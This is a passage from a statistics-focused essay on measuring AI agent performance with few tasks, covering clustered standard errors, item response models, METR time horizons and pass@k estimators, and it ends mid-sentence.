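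Suppose the invented result came from ten attempts at each of ten tasks, with ten successes on each of seven tasks, nine on each of two, and two on the last. An evaluator who counts a task as solved when most attempts succeed could report this as "9 of 10". The single-attempt success rate is also 90%. Its standard error is 7.9 percentage points when clustered by task, compared with 3.0 if the evaluator treats the 100 attempts as independent.

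The same log gives an estimate of the ICC. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, estimate w by averaging N/(N − 1) · p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) over the tasks, where p̂_i is the observed rate on task i. They then estimate τ² as s² − w/N. Subtracting w/N corrects for chance, which makes the observed rates vary even when all tasks are equally hard. For the invented log, w is 0.038, τ² is 0.058 and the ICC is 0.61.

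With ten tasks, this estimate is rough. One task produced nearly all of the between-task variance, and if the evaluator had happened to leave it out, the agent would have appeared to almost never fail. Tasks that share a codebase or a trick should also count as one cluster, which leaves even fewer units.

### Pooling in practice

Milletarì and Kundu tested the effect of pooling in a simulation. They drew success probabilities for 20 tasks uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated up to 100 attempts at each. With 20 attempts per task, the mean success rate was 48%. The standard error was 0.073 when they accounted for the grouping of attempts by task and 0.025 when they pooled all 400 attempts. Under this uniform distribution the ICC is one third, so 20 tasks can never give more precision than 60 independent results, however many attempts are made. Going from 20 to 100 attempts per task lowers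 the expected standard error only from 0.068 to 0.065, while the pooled standard error falls to 0.011.

Real agents often have a higher ICC than this. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran several models 64 times per question on two benchmarks. They used the 165 GAIA validation questions, which require reasoning and tools and come in three levels of difficulty, and 50 random FRAMES questions, which require finding and combining facts from several documents. The ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES and from 0.56 to 0.77 on the two easier levels of GAIA. On GAIA's hardest level, it was 0.63 for GPT-5 and 0.30 for GPT-4o, both with web search.

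That hardest level has 26 questions, so GPT-5 made 1,664 attempts. With an ICC of 0.63, those attempts provide about as much information as 41 independent results. The paper's first formula for a confidence interval mistakenly pools all attempts, which would give GPT-5's score of 44% a margin of about 2.4 points either way. The paper's results table reports an interval of 28% to 60%, which matches treating each question as one unit.

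The ICC is useful for deciding how useful another attempt would be, but it is a poor measure of an agent's quality. Mustahsan and colleagues also read a high ICC as a sign of a reliable agent and advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too, which is too strong. GPT-4o solved only 7% of attempts on GAIA's hardest level, and an agent that nearly always fails is quite consistent. GPT-4o's within-task variance was about 0.04, against 0.09 for GPT-5, even though GPT-5's ICC was twice as high. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has an ICC of zero.

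Zhou and colleagues measured the error from pooling by running 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, with two prompts. For new problems of the same kind, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been. For the 99 problems themselves, it was about twice as wide as necessary, because pooling treats stable differences in difficulty as random variation. The median ICC was 0.74, and on average a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of problems. Each run was a single answer at a fairly low temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words), so results on long agent tasks may well vary more between runs.

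Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 89 tasks and at least five attempts at each, is closer to the suites discussed here. Its public leaderboard data cover 52,104 attempts by 26 combinations of model and harness, most with an ICC between 0.5 and 0.8. In that range, five attempts at each of the 89 tasks give as much information as 106 to 148 independent results, rather than 445. A task-clustered bootstrap resamples whole tasks, with all their attempts, instead of single attempts. With this method, 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbouring leaderboard entries do not differ significantly. The entries ranked 5th to 13th score between 62% and 67%. For a score of 65% and an ICC of 0.65, the 95% interval for generalized accuracy extends about 8 percentage points either way.

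The benchmark's published intervals are narrower because they include only the noise between runs, which Wang (2025) calls incorrect in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. In the same example, such an interval would extend less than 3 points either way, which is right for benchmark accuracy but far too narrow for generalized accuracy.

### Run-to-run spread

Noise between runs can still be large enough to mislead. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models, each with two harnesses and two temperature settings. Each of the 12 combinations was run ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of a combination's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Runs still varied at temperature zero, which should in theory make a model deterministic. Two runs of the same agent typically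 diverged within the first 1% of their text, and a small difference in wording could lead to a different first command and then a different outcome.

The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. From this, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% probability takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. The standard deviation grows as the suite shrinks. With the same within-task variance, it would be about 10.6 points for a suite of ten tasks, so an unchanged agent could score 8 of 10 on one run and 9 of 10 on the next.

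These calculations concern only the second term of the variance. Nine runs can show that one agent beats another on those 500 tasks, but not how much of the lead would hold on other tasks. For instance, one agent in the study solved 34.4% of tasks with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which implies an ICC of about 0.5. After ten runs, the standard error is about 0.5 points for benchmark accuracy and 1.6 points for generalized accuracy.

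On a small suite, similar scores across repeated runs can be mistaken for a precise estimate. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user. Five repeats with one model gave an overall quality score of 67.3 with a standard deviation of 0.9, and the paper concludes that the compact setup is stable, which is true in the sense that a rerun gives a similar score. The agent passed the automatic checks in 116 of 160 runs, or 72.5%, and the paper's pass counts for the 32 combinations of scenario and user imply an ICC of about 0.37. Clustering by combination gives a standard error of 5.6 points for the pass rate, which is probably too low because each scenario appears in two combinations.

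### A suite with one task

The smallest possible suite has M = 1. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes "The Last Ones", one of AISI's two simulated company networks, as a single task. The agent must carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an early checkpoint (a saved version of a model still in development) was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The result of 6 of 10 mentioned earlier came from a newer checkpoint.

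The exact 95% interval for the success rate on this network is 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the later one. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.37, so two equally capable checkpoints would often differ this much. With uniform priors, there is a 90% probability that the later checkpoint has the higher success rate on this network. AISI would need about 42 attempts per checkpoint to detect a true rise from 30% to 60% with 80% probability, and each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

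A single task gives no estimate of the between-task variance, however many times it is attempted. If the intraclass correlation between attempts at the same task were 0.6, ten attempts at one task would provide about as much information as 1.6 independent results.

The number of steps completed carries more information than a pass or a fail. The earlier checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. But most of that lead comes from the three finished attempts, which account for 96 of roughly 220 steps. The seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18. The step count is therefore largely the same evidence as the completions. A reader also can't treat the 320 steps as 320 results, because an agent that gets stuck at one step also misses those that depend on it, so each attempt still counts once. Comparing the two checkpoints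 by steps would require the count for every attempt. The shaded bands on AISI's charts can't replace those counts, since they only show the range from the worst attempt to the best. They also differ from confidence intervals, which narrow as attempts are added, while these bands tend to widen.

The earlier checkpoint couldn't complete the second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", and the later one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, which AISI doesn't state, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.21 for this network alone. An exact test that combines the two networks, comparing the checkpoints within each, gives 0.07. This is moderate evidence of progress, and stronger than either network provides separately.

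The results are much better evidence that the model can complete these attacks at all. Wang notes that if a model solved an unsolved mathematical problem, nobody would object that the sample size was one. A first success on a task that every earlier model had failed is informative in the same way. But ten attempts at each of two tasks is very little data for estimating how often the model succeeds, or whether one checkpoint succeeds more often than another. AISI bases its estimates of how fast cyber capabilities are growing on its larger suite of narrower tasks, not on the two networks, and resamples both tasks and runs to show the uncertainty.

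### Splitting a fixed budget

If an evaluator can run B attempts and has plenty of tasks, the variance is τ²/M + w/B. The second term does not depend on how the attempts are divided, so the variance is lowest with as many tasks as possible and one attempt at each. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves the same result for altered versions of a coding task. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 attempts and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance. Spreading the attempts over 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than concentrating them on 10.

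This assumes that new tasks cost nothing, and for long agent tasks they are often the main expense. Suppose each task costs c_t to build and each attempt costs c_a to run. A budget then pays for M tasks at c_t + N·c_a each, and the variance is proportional to

(τ² + w/N) · (c_t + N·c_a).

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on N: τ²·c_a·N, which grows with it, and w·c_t/N, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the formula in Zhou and colleagues:

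N = √[(w/τ²) · (c_t/c_a)].

With an ICC of 0.6, w/τ² is two thirds. If a task costs $2,000 to build and an attempt costs $400, the best number of attempts per task is about two. That attempt cost is about what the strongest model costs per task on the 77-task terminal suite described earlier. With the cheapest model on that suite, at less than $4 an attempt, the best number is about 19. The exact number matters little, since five attempts instead of 19 would make the interval only about 3% wider for the same money. An evaluator who will use the tasks for many agents should spread the building cost over all of them, which again favours fewer attempts per agent.

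If the suite is fixed, even unlimited attempts can only reduce the variance of estimated generalized accuracy by a factor of 1/ICC. For the models Zhou and colleagues tested, this would narrow the interval by 14% in the median case and 23% at best. If the target is benchmark accuracy, every attempt helps, but an uneven split is more efficient. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) starts with a few attempts at every task and then uses the rest where results vary most. The ideal number of attempts at a task with success rate p_i is proportional to √(p_i(1 − p_i)), so a task with a 50% success rate should get about five times as many as one with 99%. The final score must still give each task equal weight, or the tasks with the most attempts will dominate it.

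Repeats are also useful when two similar agents attempt the same tasks. The comparison then depends on how much the gap between the agents varies from task to task, which can be small even if the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Tasks that are hard for one agent are usually hard for the other, so much of the between-task variance cancels out, but the random variation in both agents' runs remains. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that run noise usually exceeded the remaining task noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points to be significantly different if the analysis ignores the pairing. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. The benefit of repeats depends on how random the models are. On another coding benchmark, task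 noise was larger than run noise at a low temperature but smaller at a high one.

A few repeats are useful even when they barely improve the estimate, because with one attempt per task the evaluator can't separate luck from difficulty. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average score over five planned runs of 880 coding tasks. If the five runs of each task always agree, one run per task gives exactly the right score, but the evaluator can't tell from single runs that they agree. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran every task once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time, for 1,100 runs in total, and used the disagreements between the paired runs to set the width of the interval. In 15 of 16 model configurations, this interval was narrower on average than one based on runs drawn at random from the full set, with a median reduction of 31%.

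Zhou and colleagues recommend running a pilot with two or three attempts per task to estimate both variances, then using the rest of the budget for new tasks. A pilot on ten tasks would take 20 to 30 attempts.

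## Item response models for tasks of unequal difficulty

The methods so far treat task difficulty as chance variation in which tasks were sampled, so an agent that solves 9 of 10 easy tasks gets the same interval as one that solves 9 of 10 hard tasks. Item response models, which come from the statistics of school and university exams, estimate an agent's ability separately from the difficulty of the tasks it attempted. They can then predict its success on other tasks, if the difficulty of both sets of tasks is known.

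### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The simplest of these models is the Rasch model, or one-parameter logistic model. Each agent has an ability θ and each task i has a difficulty b_i, and the log-odds of success are the difference between them:

log(p_i / (1 − p_i)) = θ − b_i.

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. They are 0 for a 50% chance, 2.2 for 90% and −2.2 for 10%. When a task's difficulty equals an agent's ability, the log-odds are 0, so the agent has a 50% chance of success.

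Suppose the agent in the invented result attempted ten tasks once each, all of difficulty −2, and solved nine. A 90% success rate corresponds to log-odds of 2.2, so the agent's estimated ability is −2 + 2.2 = 0.2, and it should solve a middling task, with difficulty 0, about 55% of the time. If the ten tasks all had difficulty 2, the same score would give an estimated ability of 4.2 and a 98.5% chance of solving the middling task.

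When the tasks differ, the evaluator looks for the ability that makes the observed results most probable, called the maximum-likelihood estimate. With x_i = 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the log-likelihood is

Σ [x_i(θ − b_i) − log(1 + e^(θ − b_i))].

The derivative of the Rasch log-likelihood with respect to the agent's ability θ is Σ(x_i − p_i), which is zero when the expected number of successes equals the observed number. The ability estimate therefore depends on how many tasks the agent solved but not on which ones. An agent that fails only the easiest task gets the same estimate as one that fails only the hardest, although an evaluator who sees the first pattern should check whether the easy task is broken.

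### How precisely ten results measure ability

The standard error comes from how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its peak. Differentiating a second time and changing the sign gives the information about θ:

I(θ) = Σ p_i(1 − p_i), with a standard error of 1/√I(θ).

A task contributes p_i(1 − p_i) to the information about the agent's ability, where p_i is the agent's chance of solving it. This contribution is largest, at 0.25, when p_i is 0.5. A task that the agent solves 90% of the time contributes only 0.09, so ten such tasks give 0.9 in total and a standard error of 1.05. Four tasks with even chances would give slightly more information, 1.0 in total.

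The table applies this to a score of 9 of 10 on three different suites.

| Difficulty of the ten tasks | Estimated ability | Standard error | Predicted success on a middling task (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All −2 | 0.2 | 1.05 | 55% (13% to 91%) |
| Five at −2, five at 2 | 3.4 | 1.11 | 97% (77% to 99.6%) |
| All 2 | 4.2 | 1.05 | 98.5% (89% to 99.8%) |

In the mixed suite, the five hard tasks provide 97% of the information about the agent's ability. The agent was almost certain to solve the easy tasks, so its successes on them add very little information.

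Knowing the difficulties doesn't make the ten results more informative about the tested tasks. For tasks as hard as those in the first suite, the interval for ability corresponds to a success rate between 53% and 99%, close to the Clopper-Pearson interval of 55.5% to 99.7%. Knowing the difficulties does make it possible to predict success rates on tasks of other difficulties, but those predictions depend on the logistic curve having the right shape.

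If the agent solves all ten tasks, its ability θ has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, because the likelihood keeps rising as θ grows and every p_i approaches 1. The data still give a lower bound. For ten tasks of equal difficulty, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is 74.1%, which puts the ability at least 1.05 above the difficulty. If software reports a finite estimate for a perfect score, that estimate comes partly from a prior. With tasks of difficulty 0 and a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable ability is 1.6, which corresponds to a success rate of 84%. With a standard deviation of 3, it is 3.3, which corresponds to 96%.

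### Discrimination and repeated attempts

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a_i for each task:

log(p_i / (1 − p_i)) = a_i(θ − b_i).

A task with high discrimination separates agents just above its difficulty from agents just below it. A flaky checker lowers a task's discrimination, because good agents sometimes fail and poor ones sometimes pass. The information from a task becomes a_i² · p_i(1 − p_i). Each success counts in proportion to a_i, so the ability estimate now depends on which tasks the agent solved.

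The extra parameter, discrimination, can change predictions a lot, and the results on the ten easy tasks can't determine its value. If it were 2 instead of 1 for those tasks, solving 9 of 10 would give an estimated ability of −0.9. The predicted success rate on a middling task with the same discrimination would then fall from 55% to 14%.

Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, use four parameters per task: difficulty, discrimination, a floor for lucky guesses, and a ceiling for tasks that even a very able agent sometimes fails because of the task or the harness. Both the floor and the ceiling are plausible for agent tests, but estimating them requires results from many agents.

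The usual extension to repeated attempts treats the number of successes in N attempts at a task as binomial, with p_i from the Rasch model. The information is then N times as large as with one attempt, so ten attempts at each of the ten tasks would reduce the standard error from 1.05 to 0.33. This is correct only if attempts are independent given ability and difficulty, which they often are not.

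### Where the difficulties come from

An evaluator cannot estimate task difficulties from a single agent's results alone. The Rasch model's predictions depend only on θ − b_i, the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty, so adding 5 to the ability and to every difficulty changes no prediction. Even after fixing the zero point, an evaluator with one result per task would estimate each difficulty as infinitely low or high. The evaluator also needs data from other agents, human completion times or a prior.

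*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) had enough agents to estimate task difficulties directly. In each of its 250 tasks, an agent must find and repair security flaws planted in real software, without being told what or where the flaws are. Eleven agents made four attempts at each task, for a total of 11,000 attempts. A binomial Rasch model, with the average ability set to zero, sorted the agents into three tiers, with predicted success rates of 77%, 61% and 42% on the task of median difficulty. The model also predicts that the strongest agent would succeed less than half the time on 66 of the tasks (95% interval: 48 to 78).

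The ranking by ability matches the ranking by single-attempt success rate, as it always does when every agent makes the same number of attempts at every task. The model would matter more for ranking if agents had attempted different tasks.

The three success rates correspond to log-odds of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3, so neighbouring tiers are about 0.8 apart, which is less than the standard error of 1.05 for the invented result. Ten tasks, each with a 50% chance of success, would still give a standard error of 0.63. A small suite therefore could not reliably place a new agent in one of these tiers, even if the task difficulties had been measured precisely.

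Somewhat larger subsets do better. Duan and colleagues ran new agents on a tenth of the tasks in each of four versions of SWE-bench (between 30 and about 230 tasks) and estimated their full scores to within 4.1 percentage points on average. With only 15 tasks from the smallest version, they ranked about 88% of pairs of agents correctly. Choosing those 15 tasks well required previous agents' records on the full benchmark, including summaries of how those agents had worked.

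Past results can also provide a prior for a new agent. *Agent psychometrics* (April 2026) estimates an agent's ability as the sum of a model term and a harness term. The paper tested this on 30 model-harness combinations left out of the fitting data, which did include each model and each harness in other combinations. Before any tasks were run, the predicted ability was off by 0.79 on average. An evaluator who started from a weak prior and chose tasks at random needed about ten tasks to do as well. After about 40 tasks, the choice of prior no longer mattered.

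For a new suite that no agent has attempted, evaluators can try to predict difficulty from the task descriptions. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) predicted difficulty for 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks. The rank correlation between predicted and estimated difficulty was 0.40 when other tasks from the same benchmarks were available for training, and 0.23 on an entirely new benchmark. Such predictions may help a designer sort candidate tasks, but they are far too weak to correct the score on a ten-task suite.

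### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time a human expert needs for a task as its difficulty. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling choices, gives the formula as

log(p / (1 − p)) = β · (log h − log t),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is close to a two-parameter model, except that the slope belongs to the agent and not to the task. Because the difficulties come from human times, METR can fit each agent separately.

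The method gives results in units that are easy to understand, but a small suite leaves the horizon very uncertain. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, solving 9 of 10 one-hour tasks would give a horizon of about 39 hours, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 1,200 hours. The interval is wide because all ten tasks are too easy to show where the agent's success rate drops to half.

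METR's suite is far larger, having grown from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). METR makes about six to eight attempts per task and computes its intervals with a bootstrap that resamples families of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts. Even this suite no longer measures the strongest models precisely. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 1.1 suite.

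METR published a new version of its task suite on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should help locate the horizons of strong models, but the time humans need for them is harder to measure. METR's March analysis found that 80% of estimated times in the older suite were within a factor of four of the true value, while 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of three.

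Critics have objected to the width of METR's intervals and to what they leave out. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and the much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially. The overlap exaggerates the problem, because both models attempted largely the same tasks, and comparing them task by task could show a clear difference even though their intervals overlap. METR regards task selection as the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, so wide intervals are appropriate for each model's horizon on its own.

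The intervals are also calculated as if each task's human time were exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the uncertainty in these times widens the intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, so these problems affect the claim that a given agent has a 12-hour horizon much more than the claim that horizons have grown exponentially.

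The horizon estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the agent's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic model assigns very low probability to failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower and push the 50% point further out. Removing them therefore lowered the estimate. Using one slope for all agents reduces this problem, and it also predicted results on unseen task families better than the other curves METR tried.

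Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption that task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. They refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires a much smaller gain in ability than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

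High reliability is even harder to measure. In another January note, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of human completion time, with well under 1% of them mislabelled or unfair.

### Mixed models and partial pooling

Evaluators who don't have a measured difficulty for each task can describe the difficulties as a distribution. In a generalized linear mixed model, the log-odds of success are the agent's ability plus a random effect for each task, usually drawn from a normal distribution whose spread the evaluator estimates from the data. Generalized accuracy is the predicted success rate averaged over this distribution. It can differ noticeably from the success rate on a typical task. If an agent has a 90% chance on a task of average difficulty and the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, its generalized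 accuracy is about 80%, because it loses more on hard tasks than it gains on easy ones.

NIST fitted such models to results from 22 language models on three question benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. When the assumptions held, the estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages but had narrower intervals. The fitted difficulties also helped to check the benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for language models. Either people and models find different questions hard or the labels are poor, and both are reasons for caution about using human judgements of difficulty. NIST had many questions and many models, so an evaluator with ten tasks and one agent should not expect the same gain in precision.

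*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian version from AISI, meant to work with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. It uses partial pooling, which moves each estimate towards the average of its group, and moves it further when there is less data behind it. Suppose earlier agents had an average ability of −1 with a standard deviation of 1. For the invented result with ten easy tasks, the estimate of 0.2 has a standard error of 1.05, so the pooled estimate depends roughly equally on this agent's data and on the earlier agents. The pooled ability is about −0.4, with a standard error of 0.7, which is about a third smaller than without pooling.

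With so few data, the prior for the spread within a group has a strong effect. In one of Luettgau and colleagues' examples, an agent's abilities in coding and reasoning differ by only around 0.1 in log-odds under this prior. Thousands of results overrode it, and the estimated success rates were 47% and 84%. With ten results in each domain, the same prior would make the two estimates almost identical even if the agent had solved 9 of 10 in one domain and 5 of 10 in the other. Stable estimates from a small suite can therefore be a product of the prior. To address general concerns about priors, Luettgau and colleagues ask evaluators to state them openly and to check what results they imply before looking at the data.

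Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is less convincing, because it requires only that one credible interval lie entirely inside the other. An agent that passes 9 of 10 tasks has an interval of 59% to 98%, which contains the interval of about 71% to 87% for an agent that passes 80 of 100. The rule would call these two agents equivalent mainly because the first had so few tasks.

### When ability and difficulty are not enough

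A Rasch model uses one number per agent and one per task, and these explain a good deal about which attempts succeed. Krsteski and Meyer measured how often the model gives a randomly chosen successful attempt a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen failed one. It did so 94% of the time with the fitted difficulties and 72% when every task had the same difficulty. They fitted and checked the model on the same data, which makes it look more accurate than it is, but the difference is large.

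The model assumes that ability has a single dimension. In CWE-bench, different agents lead on different classes of security flaw, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues take this as evidence that a single score hides where each agent is weak. They may be right, but each class has only 17 to 40 tasks and the top four agents are within three points of one another overall, so the leader would often differ between classes by chance alone.

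A model with a single ability parameter also assumes that an improving agent gets better at tasks of every difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* and consider agents that improve only within a certain range of difficulty. They prove that if no task in the suite falls in that range, the evaluator can miss the improvement completely, however many attempts the agent makes. With ten tasks, the widest gap covers at least an eleventh of the difficulty scale, even if the tasks are perfectly spaced. They also estimated difficulty profiles for 25 benchmarks and found that 10 departed substantially from an even spread.

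Another assumption is that a task is equally difficult for all agents. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have similar success rates on CWE-bench, 67% and 64%, so under a binomial Rasch model they should have mixed results (some successes and some failures) on a similar number of tasks. Opus had mixed results on 66 tasks and Astra on only 44, a gap of at least two standard errors. Astra's results depend more on the task and less on the run than they would under the model.

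This is a serious problem for small suites with repeated attempts. In the invented log with ten attempts per task, the agent succeeded 90% of the time overall but only twice on the tenth task. If all ten tasks were equally difficult and the attempts independent, the probability of two or fewer successes on a given task would be about 4 in 10 million. The task may be hard for every agent, in which case its estimated difficulty should be higher, or it may be hard only for this agent, which lacks some skill or tool the task needs. One agent's log isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

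If the problem is specific to the agent, the statistical model needs an agent-by-task term. Nguyen and Fithian let the success probability for each combination of agent and task vary around the Rasch prediction, following a beta distribution. Two attempts by the same agent at the same task then have a correlation ρ that ability and difficulty don't explain. (The ICC is usually larger, because it also includes differences in difficulty that all agents share.) The number of successes follows a beta-binomial distribution, and the design effect, now with ρ in place of the ICC, reduces the information from N attempts at one task to roughly

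N · p(1 − p) / [1 + (N − 1) · ρ].

Even a small correlation limits how much repeated attempts can add. The table shows the standard error of ability for ten tasks that the agent solves 90% of the time.

| Attempts per task | No agent-by-task term | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Without the term, the standard error of the agent's ability would shrink toward zero with enough attempts, even on only ten tasks. For the invented log, the clustered standard error of 7.9 percentage points corresponds to 0.88 on the ability scale, not 0.33. The 0.88 figure is more appropriate if nobody knows how other agents did on the tenth task.

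Real agent results support the extra term. Luettgau and colleagues analysed 11,650 attempts by four models at the 165 GAIA tasks, with about ten attempts per task in each setting. On most tasks a model either always passed or always failed. A beta-binomial model predicted the results better than an otherwise identical binomial one, although both already allowed tasks to differ in difficulty. METR describes a similar pattern for GPT-5 on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, where it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of a task's difficulty for GPT-5 clearly depends on things other than how long the task takes a human, though this pattern alone doesn't show how much of that difficulty is specific to GPT-5.

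Simpler models can still be adequate. With one attempt per task, the extra term changes nothing, as the first row of the table shows. Nguyen and Fithian also note that wrongly assuming independence does not necessarily distort the fitted success curve. It mainly makes the standard errors too small, a problem that METR's bootstrap avoids. But after a perfect score on a small suite, the bootstrap gives no usable interval for either ability or a simple success rate.

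## Success in at least one of several attempts, and in all of them

If an agent always solves some tasks and never solves others, extra attempts change nothing. If its results vary from run to run, they matter a great deal. Suppose it solves a task with probability p on each of k independent attempts. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for this task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

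With a single attempt, pass@k and pass^k both equal p. With more attempts, pass@k rises and pass^k falls unless p is 0 or 1. For p = 0.3 and k = 5, pass@k is 83% and pass^k is 0.2%. Both formulas assume that every attempt starts fresh, so they don't describe retries in which the agent remembers its earlier failures.

### Estimating both from recorded attempts

Nobody knows p, so an evaluator has to work from c successes in N recorded attempts. The standard estimators are

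pass@k: 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) again counts the ways to choose k of the N attempts. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the pass@k estimator in 2021, and Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with its estimator in 2024, in the agent benchmark τ-bench.

C(N − c, k) counts the groups of k attempts that contain only failures, and it is zero if there are fewer than k failures. The pass@k estimate is therefore the share of all possible groups that contain at least one success. Both this estimate and one based only on the first k attempts have the correct expected value, because any k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. But using only the first k ignores the other attempts and makes the result depend on the order of the attempts.

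Pass@k and pass^k can differ widely on the same results. AISI recorded 3 successes in 10 attempts on its Cooling Tower network, a single-attempt rate of 30%. Of the 252 ways to choose five of those attempts, 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. The only group of ten includes all three successes, so pass@10 is 100%. Only one of the 120 groups of three consists entirely of successes, so pass^3 is 0.8%.

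A simpler method, the plug-in method, substitutes the observed rate c/N for p in the formulas. For the same log, it gives 83% for pass@5, 97% for pass@10 and 2.7% for pass^3. It is biased for k above 1 because (1 − p)^k and p^k are curved, so an overestimate of p and an equally large underestimate don't cancel out. If the true rate is 30% and an evaluator repeats the ten-attempt study many times, the plug-in estimate of pass@5 averages 76%, while the correct value is 83%. For pass^k, the plug-in estimate is instead too high on average.

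### Unit tests are not attempts

In these formulas, N counts complete runs of the agent. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes code that instead sets N to the number of unit tests for one submitted program and c to the number of tests it passes. A program that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a "pass@5" of 97.6%, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 100%. In both cases the agent made one attempt at the task and failed, so the estimate of pass@1 is zero and pass@5 cannot be estimated.

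On a synthetic benchmark with ten tasks, three simulated agents and eight attempts per task, the mistaken calculation gave scores of 96% to 98%, while the correct one gave 0% to 13%. Jiang and colleagues present the error as common in current benchmarks, but the faulty code comes from their own framework, CodeBench, and they don't identify an outside benchmark with it. Their proposed replacement, "reliability@k", is ordinary pass@k with the attempts counted properly.

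A related confusion, between tests passed and tasks solved, is easier to find in practice. Jiang and colleagues also ran a coding agent once on each of five SWE-bench Verified tasks. Its patches passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but solved only one task. A reader who sees "80%" needs to know which of the two it measures.

### Averaging over tasks

For a whole suite, pass@k is the average of the per-task values. An evaluator can't calculate it from the suite's overall success rate alone. An agent with a 50% chance of solving every task has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half has the same overall success rate, but its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 50%.

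Whenever tasks differ in difficulty, applying the formula to the overall rate makes pass@k too high and pass^k too low. In the invented log with ten attempts at each task, the overall rate of 90% would suggest a pass@5 of 99.999% and a pass^5 of 59%. The per-task calculation goes as follows:

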